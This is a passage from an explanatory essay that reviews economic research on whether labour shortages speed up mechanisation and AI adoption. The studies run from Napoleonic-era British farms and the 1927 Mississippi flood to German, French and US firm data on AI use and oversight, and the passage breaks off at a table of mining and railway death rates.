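Britain was at war with France almost continuously from 1793 to 1815. The Royal Navy grew from about 16,000 men in 1792 to about 160,000 in 1812, and the army reached 200,000 in 1813. At the peak, more than 350,000 men were under arms, or 10–14% of the adult male labour force. *Fighting for Growth* (Voth, Caprettini and Trew, 2022, forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*) tests whether farmers adopted more machines in places that lost more men.

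An official survey of Dorset in 1812 reported many new threshing machines and gave "a scarcity of labourers" as the main reason for using them. Threshing, which separates grain from the stalk, made up about half the labour on English farms between November and March. Officials in Burnham, Buckinghamshire, later told a government inquiry that a machine could do in two months the threshing that had taken the men ten.

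To measure recruitment, Voth and colleagues traced the birthplaces of about 15,000 soldiers and 30,000 sailors from military records. They found records of machines mainly in newspapers, because machines were usually sold with the farm and listed in the advertisement. They searched for ten kinds of machine in more than 10,000 parishes between 1790 and 1830 and found 4,875. For the analysis, they grouped the parishes into about 2,600 rural cells of equal size.

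Seven of the ten kinds of machine did work that people had done by hand: threshing, reaping, mowing and winnowing machines, horse hoes, horse rakes and rollers. The other three, turnip cutters, chaffing machines and cake crushers, prepared animal feed. Farms had done little of this before, so these machines created work instead of saving it. If recruiters simply went to prosperous districts where farmers bought everything new, both groups of machines should have been more common there, but if farmers were replacing missing men, only the first group should have been.

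In a simple comparison that allows for population, soil, skills, banks and region, a cell with twice as many recruits per head had about 5% more labour-saving machines than average, but no detectable increase in other machines.

### Using the depth of the sea as an instrument

This comparison could overstate or understate the effect of labour scarcity. Threshing machines might have put labourers out of work and so driven them to enlist. The navy also preferred to recruit in trading towns, where few people threshed grain. Voth and colleagues therefore use an instrument based on how the navy found its crews.

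Each captain had to man his own ship, often by sending a press gang ashore to seize men. Voth and colleagues estimate that between 51% and 86% of sailors served against their will. The largest warships needed about 15 metres of water to anchor safely, so the gang had to row or sail ashore in small boats. Where the water stayed shallow far from shore, the trip was too long. Voth and colleagues therefore use the distance from each place to the nearest water 15 metres deep as their instrument. Their analysis covers only the 886 cells within 15 km of the coast and holds distance to the coast constant.

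Two districts of Norfolk, 32 km apart, illustrate the idea. Both had fertile land and around 1,000 people, and about two-fifths of their workers were in farming. Smithdon was 2.4 km from deep water and Clackclose was 39 km away. The navy recruited in Smithdon but not in Clackclose. Smithdon ended up with 1.05 women per man, while Clackclose had equal numbers. Smithdon also had 14 labour-saving machines, compared with seven in Clackclose.

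The comparison depends on deep water not also attracting busy trading ports, which might themselves draw workers off the land. Merchant ships were smaller and mostly used different harbours, and distance to deep water does not predict where the commercial ports were. It does not predict army recruitment either. Where the navy recruited nobody, farmers near deep water had no more machines than farmers farther from it.

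The coefficients in the paper imply the following effects of doubling naval recruitment per head:

| | Labour-saving machines | Other machines |
|---|---|---|
| Average number per coastal cell | 1.44 | 0.34 |
| Extra machines | 0.68 | −0.03 |
| Extra machines, comparing cells within the same region | 1.10 | 0.12 |

The effects on labour-saving machines are large and statistically significant, but neither estimate for the other machines is distinguishable from zero. Caprettini's summary, *Where have all the workers gone?*, reports that doubling recruitment led to one extra machine.

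The contrast between the two groups is smaller in proportional terms, because there were about four times as many labour-saving machines as others to begin with. Within regions, the extra machines amount to 76% of the average for labour-saving machines and 36% for the others, although the second figure is very imprecise. In the army figures, which were estimated without an instrument, doubling recruitment goes with about 7% more labour-saving machines and 8% more of the others, so there is no proportional contrast. The case that scarcity favoured labour-saving machines in particular therefore depends on the navy figures.

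The size of the effect is also uncertain. Within regions, the instrument gives an estimate for naval recruitment about 19 times as large as the simple comparison does. Voth and colleagues attribute this mostly to patchy records, since they have crew lists for only about a third of ships and usable birthplaces for about a third of the sailors on them. Such errors do pull a simple comparison towards zero, but with a gap this wide, the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. In the latest version of the paper, Voth, Caprettini and Trew (2026) write that the naval evidence "suggests" the link is causal, a more guarded claim than in the earlier draft.

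The machines remained after the war ended and the men came back. By 1821 the navy was down to 14,000 men. In an interview for the University of St.Gallen's *How the first industrial country fought its way to riches* (2026), Caprettini describes soldiers returning to find their jobs gone. Wages stayed low for over a decade, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the Swing riots of 1830–32. A temporary shortage had led to a lasting change, as one would expect when farmers had already paid for the equipment. Some of the machines in the data may date from after the war, because the advertisements run to 1830.

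### Where there were mechanics to build and mend the machines

The effect of recruitment varied by place. Voth and colleagues used apprenticeship records from 1710 to 1791 to find places where young men had trained as blacksmiths, wheelwrights or watchmakers. In cells with at least two such apprentices, doubling recruitment was associated with about 0.28 extra labour-saving machines. In cells with none, the figure was only 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Having a single apprentice made no difference.

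Almost all of the link in the simple comparison therefore comes from places with several mechanics. This supports the view that labour scarcity leads employers to adopt machines only where someone nearby can maintain them. The records predate the war, so the machines cannot have attracted these apprentices during it. But mechanics were not randomly assigned to places, and there is no instrument for them. A district with two watchmakers may also have had richer or more curious farmers. Voth and colleagues now say only that the effect of scarcity "appears to be larger" where mechanics were plentiful.

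The response to recruitment was also stronger where country banks offered credit, presumably because a farmer who was short of men still had to find the money for a thresher.

Farmers' early purchases also seem to have improved the machines. The Royal Agricultural Society of England held competitions for threshing machines from 1841, and Voth and colleagues collected results for 306 entries. Makers near places that had adopted more threshers entered machines that threshed more grain per worker. With more machines in use, local craftsmen had more chances to see what went wrong with them.

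French evidence also suggests that skill matters. Bergeaud, Chaniot and Malgouyres (2025), in *Escaping Labor Scarcity*, study the First World War, which killed a much larger share of the men in some parts of France than in others. Where more men died, inventors later filed more patents, mostly for labour-saving technology, but only in counties that were well educated before the war. That added about 6,000 patents over 15 years, roughly as many as France produced in a typical pre-war year. Wages grew faster and farmers used more machines where losses were heavier.

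Results for an earlier period in France are less clear. Raphaël Franck's *Labor Scarcity, Technology Adoption and Innovation* uses the cholera pandemics of the nineteenth century, and Voth and colleagues describe its findings on technology adoption as ambiguous. This is consistent with Acemoglu's model, in which scarcity can push different industries in opposite directions. The effects of an epidemic are also harder to interpret than those of a press gang, because an epidemic kills customers and mechanics along with labourers, leaving employers with less reason to expand and less help with new equipment.

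### Mississippi plantations after the flood of 1927

In the spring of 1927, the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. The cotton plantations on this land depended on Black labourers and sharecroppers, who farmed a plot in return for part of the crop. Landowners kept these workers partly by offering them protection from racial violence. Hornbeck and Naidu (2013, *When the Levee Breaks*) use the flood to study what planters did when many of these workers left.

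The flood drove families into Red Cross camps, which local planters effectively controlled. Guards forced Black men to work on the levees and beat some who tried to leave. Planters could apply to have "their" labour sent back. After this, few people had reason to believe the planters' promises of protection, and many kept leaving for Chicago and other northern cities.

Hornbeck and Naidu follow 163 cotton-growing counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee from 1900 to 1970. They compare counties in the same state that had looked similar before the flood but had different shares of their land flooded. By 1930, the Black share of the population had fallen by 14% in flooded counties relative to the others, and most of this decline lasted for decades. The total population hardly changed because white workers moved in, but landowners still lost the workers they could pay least.

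The table shows how farming changed in a fully flooded county relative to an unflooded one, after allowing for geography. The percentages are converted from the paper's estimates.

| Change since 1925 | 1930 | 1940 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of farm machinery | −7% | +46% | +124% |
| Number of tractors | +60% | +159% | +58% |
| Average farm size | +4% | +20% | +106% |

Of the 1930 figures, only the rise in tractors is statistically distinguishable from zero. Because tractors were rare, that rise amounted to about one extra per hundred farms, and by 1940 the difference was still only one per 25 farms. Planters also kept more mules and horses than their neighbours for a time, about 17% more in 1940, but later gave them up faster. Their response to a sudden loss of workers took a decade to become visible and several decades to complete.

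The pace was slow in large part because cotton still had to be picked by hand. Tractors could plough and plant, but there was no practical picking machine until around the middle of the century. Planters who needed dozens of pickers in the autumn often kept them on year-round contracts, so they gained little by saving labour in the spring. Once mechanical pickers became available, farms in flooded counties grew quickly.

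The timing is evidence against another possible explanation, that the flood destroyed old equipment and planters replaced it with better models. In that case, machinery should have jumped in value straight after the flood, and other counties should have caught up as their own equipment wore out. Instead, by 1930 flooded counties had only recovered their losses, and the gap opened later. Hornbeck and Naidu also checked counties near other large southern rivers, which did not flood, and found no comparable change. The later figures deserve more caution than the earlier ones, because by 1970 flooded and unflooded counties had also been through the New Deal, a world war and the civil rights movement.

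Planters bought machines to limit their losses after the flood, and would rather have had the workers back. The value of their land did not rise, as it would have if buyers had expected mechanised farming to be more profitable than the old system.

### American farms after the Bracero programme

From 1942 to 1964, the Bracero programme brought Mexican men to the United States for seasonal farm work. The US government ended it in the hope that farmers would hire Americans at better wages. In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018) test whether they did. Almost half a million workers lost access to these jobs. Some states had relied heavily on these workers and others not at all, so the paper compares farm wages and employment across states by how much each had relied on them.

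Wages did not rise most in the states that lost the most workers, although they should have if growers had kept the same crops and methods. In their 2017 working paper, Clemens and colleagues reject the wage increase that this simple theory predicts and find no detectable effect on wages or employment. Growers had instead adopted methods that used less labour or changed what they grew.

Their response depended on whether a usable machine already existed. Engineers and plant breeders at the University of California had spent years developing a tomato harvester and a tomato tough enough to withstand it. Growers had hardly used the harvester before 1964, but by the end of the decade it picked nearly all of California's tomatoes for processing. No such machine existed for asparagus or strawberries, and growers in the exposed states produced less of both.

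A made-up example shows how both responses can keep wages down even when pickers are scarce. Suppose picking an acre of tomatoes takes 100 hours. At $1.50 an hour this costs $150, and harvesting by machine costs $180, so the grower hires pickers. When the braceros leave, the grower will pay other workers up to $1.80 an hour, because above that the machine is cheaper. An asparagus grower also needs 100 hours an acre but has no machine. If an acre of asparagus brings in $190 after all costs except picking, this grower will pay up to $1.90 an hour and will plant something else if wages go higher.

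Many California growers mechanised or abandoned a crop after 1964, so a researcher who saw flat wages there might wrongly conclude that growers had no trouble finding workers.

The shortage also affected invention. Shmuel San (2023), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, matched patents to crops and found that after 1964 inventors turned sharply towards the crops that had depended most on braceros. The increase was larger for technology for the most labour-intensive tasks, such as harvesting. But patents filed in 1967 could not help growers who had crops to harvest in 1965. San also finds that changes in farm values suggest that owners lost money, much as Hornbeck and Naidu find for planters.

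Whether a firm short of workers can turn to AI agents depends heavily on whether a suitable agent already exists or has yet to be invented. A firm that cannot find people to match invoices can subscribe to an agent that does this. If no agent can yet do the job, the firm is in the same position as the asparagus growers and will turn work away.

### Immigration, ageing and factory machinery

If scarcity encourages automation, a larger supply of workers should discourage it. Ethan Lewis (2011), in *Immigration, Skill Mix, and Capital Skill Complementarity*, tested this on American factories in the 1980s and 1990s. Immigrants tend to settle where others from their country already live, so some cities gained many more workers with little schooling than others did, for reasons unrelated to local factories. Plants in those cities adopted less automation machinery per unit of output. They had started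 with automation plans similar to those of plants elsewhere, which makes it less likely that immigrants had chosen cities whose industries used little automation.

The machines in Lewis's study replaced the least skilled workers but complemented those with somewhat more education. A shortage of the more educated group would therefore have slowed automation, as in Acemoglu's theory.

Ageing makes workers scarce more gradually. Acemoglu and Restrepo's data on ageing and robots match their model's prediction about which industries respond most, so here too, adoption depended partly on what machines could do. They also found more robot-related activity in parts of the United States that were ageing faster. Places within one country share most laws and institutions, so differences in those are less likely to explain the pattern.

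Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026) look beyond robots in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*. They find that countries and regions with lower birth rates produce more labour-saving patents and have faster productivity growth. They use deaths in the Second World War to separate the effect of having few young workers from that of having a small population, and find that the lack of young workers explains the results. This fits the theory, in which a smaller population can also discourage innovation. But employers can see an ageing workforce coming decades ahead, so their response to it is weak evidence of what a manager does when three people resign in the same month.

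Russia's invasion of Ukraine offers a present-day contrast with Britain's war. Russia has recruited hundreds of thousands of men to fight, and many others have emigrated. According to Foreign Policy's *The Cure for Russia's Labor Shortage Is Worse Than the Disease* (2026), automation has advanced too slowly to replace these workers. This is a commentator's judgement, not a comparison between regions, but it suggests that severe scarcity does not guarantee rapid automation.

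### What employers did besides buying machines

Employers in these studies usually tried several things at once, and some of them reduced the need for machines.

Many employers raised pay. In Yorkshire in 1800, a contemporary reported that farm wages had generally gone up by 20–25% because the army and navy had taken so many men. Caprettini finds the same pattern across the country in wage data from parliamentary reports. Higher pay can attract workers from elsewhere, but if the whole country is short of them, a farmer who fills a job this way leaves another farmer with a vacancy.

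Others lowered their standards. An 1805 account of Herefordshire contains the complaint that recruitment had left the farmer with "but little opportunity of selection". A farmer who takes on a worse worker than planned has still filled the post, so this response doesn't show up in a count of unfilled vacancies. It matters for oversight because somebody still has to watch the new worker or machine.

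Employers also looked for workers in other places. Mississippi planters had tried recruiting Chinese and Italian workers before the flood, with little success, and afterwards white workers moved into the flooded counties. The same thing happened on a larger scale when the United States cut immigration from Europe in the 1920s. *The Effect of Immigration Restrictions on Local Labor Markets* (Abramitzky, Ager and colleagues, 2022) finds that cities replaced the missing Europeans with Americans from elsewhere and with immigrants from Mexico and Canada, who did not face the same limits. Farmers turned to machinery instead, and mining, which had depended heavily on immigrants, shrank.

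That study covers all the main responses in a single episode, and the ones that involve no new technology are at least as prominent as the one that does. Cuts in production are easy to overlook because closed mines and fields that have gone back to grass drop out of any survey of machine use. If a researcher counts only farms still growing strawberries, scarcity may seem to have had little effect.

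Finally, some employers used force. The navy used the press gangs to make up for a shortage of sailors, and planters used the camps on the Mississippi to deal with a shortage of field hands. Before the flood, laws in the American South had already banned planters from hiring away each other's workers. Employers who can hold on to workers this way have less need to offer better terms or buy a tractor.

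Public opinion could also delay mechanisation. Delta & Pine Land, one of the country's largest cotton plantations, experimented with tractors in the early 1930s but did not adopt them until the Second World War. Hornbeck and Naidu explain that such a large company was reluctant to anger the public by putting people out of work during the Depression. Its managers waited until labour was scarce enough that few people would object.

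### What the researchers did not measure

Together, these studies are strong evidence that a sudden shortage of workers speeds up the adoption of machines that replace them, if such machines exist and employers can pay for them and keep them running. Most exceptions occur where one of those conditions is missing. The evidence covers two centuries and several kinds of shock, and is much better than a comparison of Britain with America or France.

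However, none of these researchers set out to measure whether anyone supervised the machines or whether the machines were safe. Voth and colleagues know that a farm had a thresher because an advertisement listed it, but the advertisement did not include who fed the thresher or whether that person had done so before. Hornbeck and Naidu have the value of farm equipment, Lewis has the types of machinery in each plant, and Acemoglu and Restrepo have the number of robots. None of these data distinguish well-run machines from dangerous ones.

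The finding about mechanics comes closest to addressing oversight. Recruitment hardly raised adoption in places without mechanics, which suggests that farmers who were short of men did not buy machines regardless of whether anybody could maintain them. But the mechanics who repaired threshers did not stay to supervise the labourers using them. A thresher that nobody can mend also stops working, so its owner notices, whereas an AI agent that nobody checks may go on producing plausible work for months. A lack of skilled people is therefore less likely to keep a firm from using an AI agent than it was to keep a farmer from buying a thresher.

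A researcher with parish records of injuries could use the same events to study safety, by checking whether farms near deep water had more accidents per machine than farms near shallow water. The competition results that Voth and colleagues collected can't show this, because they record how many sheaves each machine threshed per worker, not how many people it hurt. Threshing machines injured enough workers that Parliament eventually required guards on them.

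## Company data: do hiring difficulties lead firms to AI?

Employers in the natural experiments could not have adopted AI. More recent studies use company records to check whether firms that cannot fill their posts go on to adopt it. But in most of these studies, no outside event such as a press gang or a flood made labour scarce, and a firm with vacancies today usually has them because it decided to hire.

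### German firms with unfilled vacancies

The most direct evidence comes from *Evidence on the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (Carioli, Czarnitzki and Fernández, 2026), which uses the Mannheim Innovation Panel, a yearly survey of German firms in manufacturing, utilities and business services. Firms reported how many vacancies in 2017 they had not filled as planned, and about 37% had at least one such vacancy. A year later, firms reported whether they used AI. The study leaves out firms that already had AI before 2017, so that any shortage came before adoption. Of the remaining 2,973 firms, 86 had adopted AI.

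Among firms with unfilled vacancies, 4.2% adopted AI (about 46 of 1,095), compared with 2.1% of the others (about 40 of 1,878). At the lower rate, the first group would have had about 23 adopters, so the difference amounts to about 23 firms. Firms with unfilled vacancies were also typically about twice as large as the others, and large firms adopt AI more often.

Carioli and colleagues therefore allow for size, age, research spending, the share of graduates, recent purchases of new production technology, and industry. If V is the number of unfilled vacancies, their measure of shortage is

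S = ln(V + 0.5) − ln(0.5) = ln(2V + 1)

which is zero for a firm with none. Each unit of S raises the probability of adopting AI by 0.0106. One unfilled vacancy makes S about 1.1 and adds 1.2 percentage points, while five make it 2.4 and add 2.5 points. A related model that suits yes-or-no outcomes better gives a similar answer. In that model, an average-sized firm with no unfilled vacancies has a 2.4% chance of adopting AI, and five unfilled posts add 2.2 points. Hiring five more employees adds only 0.2.

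However, the number of unfilled posts also depends on how many posts a firm tries to fill. Suppose two firms of the same size each fail to fill one vacancy in ten, but one is growing fast and posts 50 vacancies while the other posts ten. The growing firm has five unfilled posts and the other has one, although hiring is equally hard for both. The estimate would predict an AI adoption rate 1.4 points higher for the growing firm, but growing firms might adopt more AI because they buy more technology of every kind.

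### Testing the instruments

To deal with this problem, Carioli and colleagues use two instruments. The first is the number of people in a firm's district who worked for bankrupt firms, whom other firms can then hire. The second is the average number of open vacancies in the same district and narrowly defined sector, since a firm has more trouble hiring when nearby firms want the same people. With these instruments, the estimate rises from 0.0106 to 0.0233, so five unfilled vacancies would add 5.6 points.

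Nearly all of the result depends on local vacancies, which predict S very strongly. The bankruptcy instrument adds very little, since doubling the number of people in bankrupt firms lowers S by only about 0.016, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. The two instruments pass a standard test of whether their estimates are compatible, but this is not very reassuring, because the bankruptcy estimate is too imprecise for the test to detect a conflict.

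Local vacancies are a doubtful instrument, because a local boom in the sector could raise both vacancies and spending on AI.

The average also seems to include the firm's own vacancies. It is never zero among the 1,095 firms with a shortage, but sometimes is among the other firms. This would follow if each firm counted towards its own average, because a firm with an unfilled vacancy must have had a vacancy. Few districts can have many surveyed firms in so narrow a sector. Where there is only one, the "local" average would be that firm's own hiring plans, which the instrument was meant to replace.

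The rise in the estimate is also suspicious. If growing firms both post more vacancies and buy more AI, a good instrument should remove that effect and lower the estimate. Random errors in the shortage measure could explain the rise, but so could a flawed instrument or chance, since the margins of error overlap.

The study is therefore good evidence that German firms with unfilled vacancies were more likely to adopt AI afterwards, but much weaker evidence that the vacancies caused this.

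### Graduates, engineers and later surveys

The link appeared mainly in firms looking for graduates. Among firms whose vacancies did not require a degree, those with more unfilled posts were no more likely to adopt AI. Carioli and colleagues found the same contrast for STEM skills, which here include computer science, mathematics and engineering. They suggest that firms use AI for some of the analytical work of the graduates they cannot find.

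Plans to introduce AI could also cause the hiring difficulties. A firm that plans to introduce AI may advertise for a data scientist, find one three months late, and then introduce AI as planned. It would count as a firm with a shortage of STEM skills that turned to AI, although the plan for AI created the vacancy. The data don't show which posts stayed unfilled. A firm that hired its engineers on time but could not find a driver would fall into the same group.

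Carioli and colleagues then followed the firms through the 2021, 2023 and 2025 surveys, the last of which covers the years when generative AI spread.

| AI use | Firms | Effect of having any unfilled vacancy in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| In the 2019 survey | 2,973 | +1.2 points |
| In the 2019 survey, with instruments | 2,973 | +6.2 points |
| In the 2021, 2023 or 2025 survey | 2,183 | +4.2 points |
| Same, only firms without AI in 2019 | 2,123 | +4.3 points |

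The later figures, which do not use the instruments, show that the link continued after the first wave of adopters. But a vacancy from 2017 can hardly be the direct reason for buying AI in 2024. More likely, some firms have trouble hiring year after year, or the firms that were expanding in 2017 were also more ambitious with technology later.

The data cover AI in general, and the AI in the 2019 survey was quite different from an AI agent. About half of the adopters used image recognition, and about half used machine learning. The later surveys include autonomous systems, but Carioli and colleagues group these with older knowledge-based systems. Firms with a shortage in 2017 were also more likely to use technologies in this combined group. The data don't record whether anyone supervised the AI.

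### American firms that discussed labour shortages

Harford, He and Qiu (2026), in *Firm-Level Labor Shortage Exposure*, measured labour shortages from what managers and analysts said in earnings calls, where listed companies discuss their results. They trained a language model to recognise sentences about labour shortages and applied it to 119,004 calls by 4,261 US firms between 2005 and 2021. A firm's exposure in a given year is the share of sentences in its calls that year that are about labour shortages.

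The measure appears to track real shortages, although managers might blame a shortage for poor results that had another cause. The measure is higher in states and industries with low unemployment, and it rose after the US tightened immigration policy in 2017. Firms with higher exposure also later spent more per employee.

These firms increased their capital and research spending the following year and employed fewer people per million dollars of assets. Over the next three years, they produced more patents for production processes, while their other patents hardly changed. This difference, like the one between threshing machines and turnip cutters on British farms, suggests that prosperity alone does not explain the increase. The firms also invested more in staff with AI skills and produced more AI patents.

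Firms that were short of money raised wages more than other firms did and invested less in labour-saving technology. How long the shortage lasted also mattered. An earlier draft, *Firm-Level Labor-Shortage Exposure* (Harford, He and Qiu, 2023), found that repeated shortages led firms to invest more and employ fewer people.

The data end in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the AI measures identify firms that developed their own AI. Buying an AI agent by subscription costs much less up front. Firms like those in Harford and colleagues' data that responded to shortages by raising wages because they could not afford automation might now be able to buy an agent but still be unable to pay for oversight such as testing and review.

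### French firms that shrank

Some firms respond to hiring difficulties by doing less. *Hiring Difficulties and Firm Growth* (Le Barbanchon, Ronchi and Sauvagnat, 2025) links French vacancy records for 2010–2017 to company accounts. Its instrument avoids the main weaknesses of the German one. For each firm, it measures how hard local employers in other industries found it to fill the same occupations, weighted by the firm's mix of jobs in 2009. A furniture maker that employed many electricians in 2009, for instance, would count as facing difficulties when local builders took longer to find electricians, whatever its own hiring plans.

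A typical increase in hiring difficulties (one standard deviation) lowered employment by about nine percentage points, and capital fell by a similar amount. A firm with 100 employees and €5 million of equipment would end up with about 91 employees and €4.55 million of equipment, which is still €50,000 per employee. On average, then, the French firms shrank without automating, and their sales and profits fell too.

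In the French study, both employment and capital fell most when the hard-to-fill jobs were highly skilled and non-routine. This is the opposite of the German pattern, in which firms looking for graduates turned to AI. The French result fits the case in Acemoglu's theory where technology depends on the scarce workers. The results may differ because the equipment of the 2010s could not do a graduate's analytical work, while AI sometimes can. But the French study has the more convincing method, so its result is a reason to doubt that the German vacancies caused firms to adopt AI.

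French firms also raised the pay of existing staff, kept them in their jobs longer and lowered hiring standards, but did not increase working hours.

### AI spread among programmers as hiring slowed

Adoption of AI for programming grew while programmers were becoming easier to find. If labour scarcity were the main reason to adopt AI, adoption should have slowed. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 large firms and their use of GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code and answers questions about it. Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Hiring of technical workers at these firms began to fall in March 2022, ten months before the business version of Copilot came out. By mid-2025, 62% of the firms had adopted it. Copilot alone does not explain the slump, because the monthly hiring rate also fell at firms that never adopted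 it, from 2.7% at the start of 2022 to 1.8% at the end of 2024.

Before Copilot's launch, early adopters were hiring more workers than other firms were, so growth could again explain both their adoption and any unfilled vacancies.

Administrative convenience also affected when firms adopted Copilot. Large firms review their GitHub contracts on fixed dates, when their legal, security and purchasing staff are already meeting. Reaching such a date raised the share of firms with Copilot by about 19 percentage points within a year. GitHub and its customers had set the dates before Copilot's launch, so Raymond and Dillon could use them as an instrument to estimate Copilot's effect on hiring.

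A year after their review, firms were hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers per month than firms still waiting for theirs. Only about a fifth of the firms had adopted Copilot because of the review, so the effect on those firms must have been several times larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that they made 29% fewer technical hires per quarter, but the uncertainty range runs from 61% fewer to 9% more. The decline was concentrated among junior workers in jobs that are mostly coding.

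Firms also advertised 14% fewer technical posts, but the posts stayed open for as long as before. Raymond and Dillon conclude that firms wanted fewer workers, not that they had more trouble finding them. The finding shows that AI can reduce vacancies, though not why the firms bought Copilot. A survey that measured AI use and vacancies in the same year might therefore find fewer vacancies at firms with AI, even if a shortage had led them to adopt it. Carioli and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring vacancies before AI use.

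Copilot's effect on hiring does not show up in national totals. Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, found no drop in job postings at US firms or in industries that used more AI. They looked only at total postings, so new postings elsewhere in the same firm could offset a fall in junior programming jobs.

### Growing firms and replaced freelancers

Payment records confirm that AI adopters tend to be growing firms. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) matched employment data to the AI spending of 21,559 US firms that use Ramp, a business payments company. In the year before adoption, the median adopter's headcount grew by 6.0%, compared with 1.6% at firms that never adopted AI. About a third of adopters had venture capital funding, compared with a tenth of the others.

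After adopting AI, the firms that spent the most on it per employee grew their headcount by about 10% relative to similar firms that adopted later. Light spenders saw no change. Firms that expand this quickly can evidently hire, although they may still have some posts they can't fill. The result seems to contradict the Copilot study, possibly because the heavy spenders averaged only 27 employees, while the firms with GitHub contracts averaged about 8,000. The heavy spenders also differed somewhat from their comparison group before adoption, so AI may not have caused all of the growth.

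Some firms have replaced workers who were easy to find. Online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr let firms hire freelance writers or programmers without a lengthy search. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) used Ramp's records to follow firms that had paid for such freelancers in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release. By the second quarter of 2025, more than half had stopped paying for them. Among the firms that had relied most on freelancers, each one-dollar drop in spending on freelancers was associated with a three-cent rise in spending on AI.

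This suggests that firms replaced freelancers to save money, although Stevens notes that the reason cannot be determined from the data. The saving is also uncertain, because the figure was ten times as high, at 30 cents, for firms that had relied on freelancers somewhat less.

The payments also leave out the time employees spend instructing the AI and checking its work. Suppose a firm cuts $10,000 of freelance work and spends $300 more on AI, so it appears to save $9,700. If its staff spend 100 hours on instructions and checks, at $50 an hour, the saving falls to $4,700. The firm therefore has a financial reason to skip the checks even if it has no trouble hiring.

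### AI prices and firms' stated reasons

A fall in the price of AI might also explain its spread, but business users seem to respond little to price. Anthropic charges businesses that build its AI model, Claude, into their own software by the amount of text Claude processes, so some tasks cost more than others. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, analysed a million records of such use from August 2025. Among otherwise similar tasks, one that cost 10% less was used only about 3% more. They call this result preliminary. It compares different tasks at one time, not the same task before and after a price cut.

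Firms may respond weakly to AI prices even when labour scarcity is driving them to adopt AI. In the insurance example, an agent costs £2 per claim and a worker costs £16. A 10% cut in the agent's price saves the insurer 20p per claim, while a 10% rise in wages adds £1.60 to the cost of using a worker. When AI is this cheap compared with labour, its exact price matters far less than the wage. This weak response is therefore evidence against cheaper AI as the main motive, but it doesn't show whether firms adopt AI because workers are scarce or because they want to cut the wage bill.

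Few surveys directly measure whether firms adopted AI because they could not hire. Singapore would be a good place to study this, since its government promotes AI partly to address an ageing workforce and a persistent labour shortage. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Among Firms* (Soon, 2026) reports on a Ministry of Manpower survey of 2,560 private-sector workplaces between January and March 2026. It gives no figures on firms' reasons for adopting AI, so it shows that labour scarcity motivates the government but not whether it motivates firms.

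Of the surveyed firms that were using or testing AI, 70.7% said its main effect on employees' work was higher productivity. Only 8.5% reported less hiring and 6.2% a smaller headcount, while 13.9% had created new jobs related to AI. These answers are consistent with several motives for adopting AI, including a wish to cover unfilled posts.

The survey is more informative about what holds firms back from using AI. A lack of skilled staff was an obstacle for 42.4% of firms, and high costs were an obstacle for 44.9%. This supports the prediction that a shortage of people who can set up and direct AI slows its adoption. Smaller firms were also much less likely to be preparing rules for its use. Among firms that used or planned to use AI, 13.5% of those with fewer than 200 employees had started or planned such policies, compared with 37.5% of those with more than 500.

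### Where workers are scarce and where AI is spreading

Estimates of how many firms use AI depend on how the survey is done. In Singapore, 21.1% of firms used AI, or 28.5% if firms that only planned to use it are included, and only 3.8% of all firms had built it into their processes. In the United States, the Census Bureau's figure was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, while a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta put it at about 78% in November 2025. Kharazian and colleagues explain that the US figures differ because executives know about AI use throughout the firm and because the Census counts every firm equally, including many small ones. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reported that the Census figure had risen to a quarter by December 2026.

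The industries with the worst labour shortages are mostly not the ones that use AI most. In Harford and colleagues' data, construction and transport were among the industries where firms discussed shortages most. During the pandemic, restaurants and social services moved up the list. The payment records show how many firms in these industries were paying for AI in December 2025:

| US industry | Share of firms paying for AI |
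|---|---|
| Information, including software | 53.7% |
| Finance and insurance | 43.6% |
| Professional and technical services | 36.0% |
| Transport and warehousing | 22.5% |
| Construction | 15.1% |
| Health care and social assistance | 14.3% |
| Hotels and restaurants | 11.5% |

The pattern is similar in Singapore, where 74.1% of information and communications firms have adopted AI, compared with 21.9% of food and beverage firms. Legal services may be an exception, because they were among the American industries that discussed shortages most and they belong to professional services, where AI use is fairly high.

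Scarcity may still encourage adoption despite this. An AI agent cannot lay bricks or carry plates, so a building firm or restaurant that is short of workers has little use for one except in the office. A fair test would compare firms that need the same kind of office work but differ in how hard it is to hire for it. The industry data on shortages also end in 2021, so they cover different years from the AI figures, which count all paid AI, not just agents.

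The Anthropic records come closer to measuring the use of agents, because in 77% of them the business had handed a task to Claude instead of working on it with Claude. About 44% of the records involved tasks typical of computing and mathematical jobs, and roughly 10% involved office and administrative tasks. Businesses therefore delegated most in software, where hiring had been falling for three years. This is the clearest sign that firms hand work to AI even when workers who could do it are available.

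However, a software team can have plenty of applicants for the work it gives to AI and still struggle to find people to review that work. At firms that adopted Copilot because of a contract review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced engineers, who are best able to check AI-written code, held steady. The experienced engineers they hired also had more years of experience than before and were more likely to have a postgraduate degree.

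## Accident records: what happens to safety when labour is scarce or expensive

Accident records bear more closely than adoption studies on whether labour scarcity leads firms to cut back on checking, because training, maintenance and supervision take time that an employer under pressure could put into production. The records are evidence only by analogy, since they concern injuries to workers rather than mistakes by AI agents. But they cover more than a century, and mining deaths are harder to overlook than bookkeeping errors.

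### American mines and railways

Industrial work in nineteenth-century America was unusually dangerous. In *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880–1970* (2001), the economist Mark Aldrich compares American death rates with those in Britain, where wages were lower.

| Deaths per 1,000 workers per year | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Coal miners, 1890–94 | 3.29 (hard coal), 2.52 (soft coal) | 1.61 |
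| Coal miners, 1900–04 | 3.13 (hard coal), 3.53 (soft coal) | 1.28 |
| All railway workers, 1889 | 2.67 | 1.14 |
| All railway workers, 1901 | 2.50 | 0.89 |
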